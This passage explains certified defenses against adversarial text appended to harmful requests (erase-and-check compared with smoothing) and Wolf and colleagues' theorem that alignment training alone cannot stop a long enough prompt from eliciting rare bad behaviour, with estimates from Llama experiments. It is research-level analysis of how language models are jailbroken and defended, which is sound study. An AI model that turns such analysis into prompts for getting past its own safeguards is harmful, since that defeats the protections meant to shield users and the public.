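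Kumar and colleagues explain why smoothing tends to certify less than their own method. Smoothing needs a majority of versions to look harmful, while erase-and-check needs only one. They adapted smoothing to text added at the end and proved that, with up to d tokens erased and s versions flagged, it cannot certify additions longer than

min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋)

At d = 20, that is ten tokens at most, and three if the filter flags only four of the 21 versions. Erase-and-check covers all 20 tokens in both cases because it doesn't need a majority. It doesn't need one because it doesn't have to protect harmless requests from users who want them refused.

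### Wolf and colleagues' limit theorem

The certificates rely on a filter around the model. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) argues that training alone cannot provide this protection. Under certain assumptions, it proves that for any bad behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible, some request will bring it out.

The proof treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a bad component and a good one:

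P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component, and refusal training makes this weight very small. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1. The bad component's average score must be at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. The bad component must also remain distinguishable from the good one, meaning that the KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence stays above a constant β on average, however much text the bad component has already produced.

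The theorem then follows from Bayes' rule. After the model has received a text s, the odds in favour of the bad component are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies these odds by about e^β. Since the odds grow exponentially, they eventually overcome any positive α. Wolf and colleagues prove that a text of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences exists after which the model's average score is below γ + ε, where ε is any small margin.

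Experiments on Llama models gave estimates of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ε = 0.1, the formula then requires the user to write between about one and seven sentences. Further training increases this length very slowly. At β = 5, a developer has to make α 148 times smaller to add one sentence. Choosing the best of n responses adds only ln(n)/β sentences, or 1.4 for n = 1,000 at the same β. System instructions that encourage good behaviour add to the required length in proportion to their own length, and the model's well-behaved replies in a conversation also increase it.

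A test on Llama 2 13B Chat required a retrained copy of the model to stand in for the bad component. Behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the estimate. These experiments tested agreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the numbers may be quite different for refusals of weapons requests. Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in its base version. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

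The argument depends mostly on the mixture assumption. Wolf and colleagues observe that any distribution can be split into two components. However, a distribution may have no split that meets both conditions. For example, a model might write a harmful sentence one time in a million, regardless of the text before it. Harm then has a positive probability, but no request can raise it. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no component that stays bad for sentence after sentence. Training a model to turn back from a harmful opening aims at something similar, since it makes bad behaviour less likely to persist. Real models probably lie between this example and the kind of model Wolf and colleagues assume. Shallowly trained models readily continued from a harmful opening, which suggests that they are closer to the kind Wolf and colleagues assume.

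Wolf and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The theorem concerns the next sentence, so applying it to a long harmful answer would require scores for larger units of text. It assumes that every sentence has a correct score, though people often disagree about what is harmful. The experiment needed a substitute for the bad component because that component is not directly available in a real model. The length in the theorem is only an upper bound, so shorter texts may work, and a cap on the length of requests is therefore a guardrail only in theory.

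The theorem also doesn't cover filters that can refuse. A method that chooses the best of n responses must return one of them even if all are harmful, while a filter can return none. Erase-and-check is therefore compatible with the theorem. Even if some request completely defeats the training of the model behind the filter, the filter will still block that request if it consists of a harmful request the filter recognises and at most d added tokens. The texts in the theorem can run to several sentences, which is often more than 20 tokens, and they need not contain a request that the filter would recognise.
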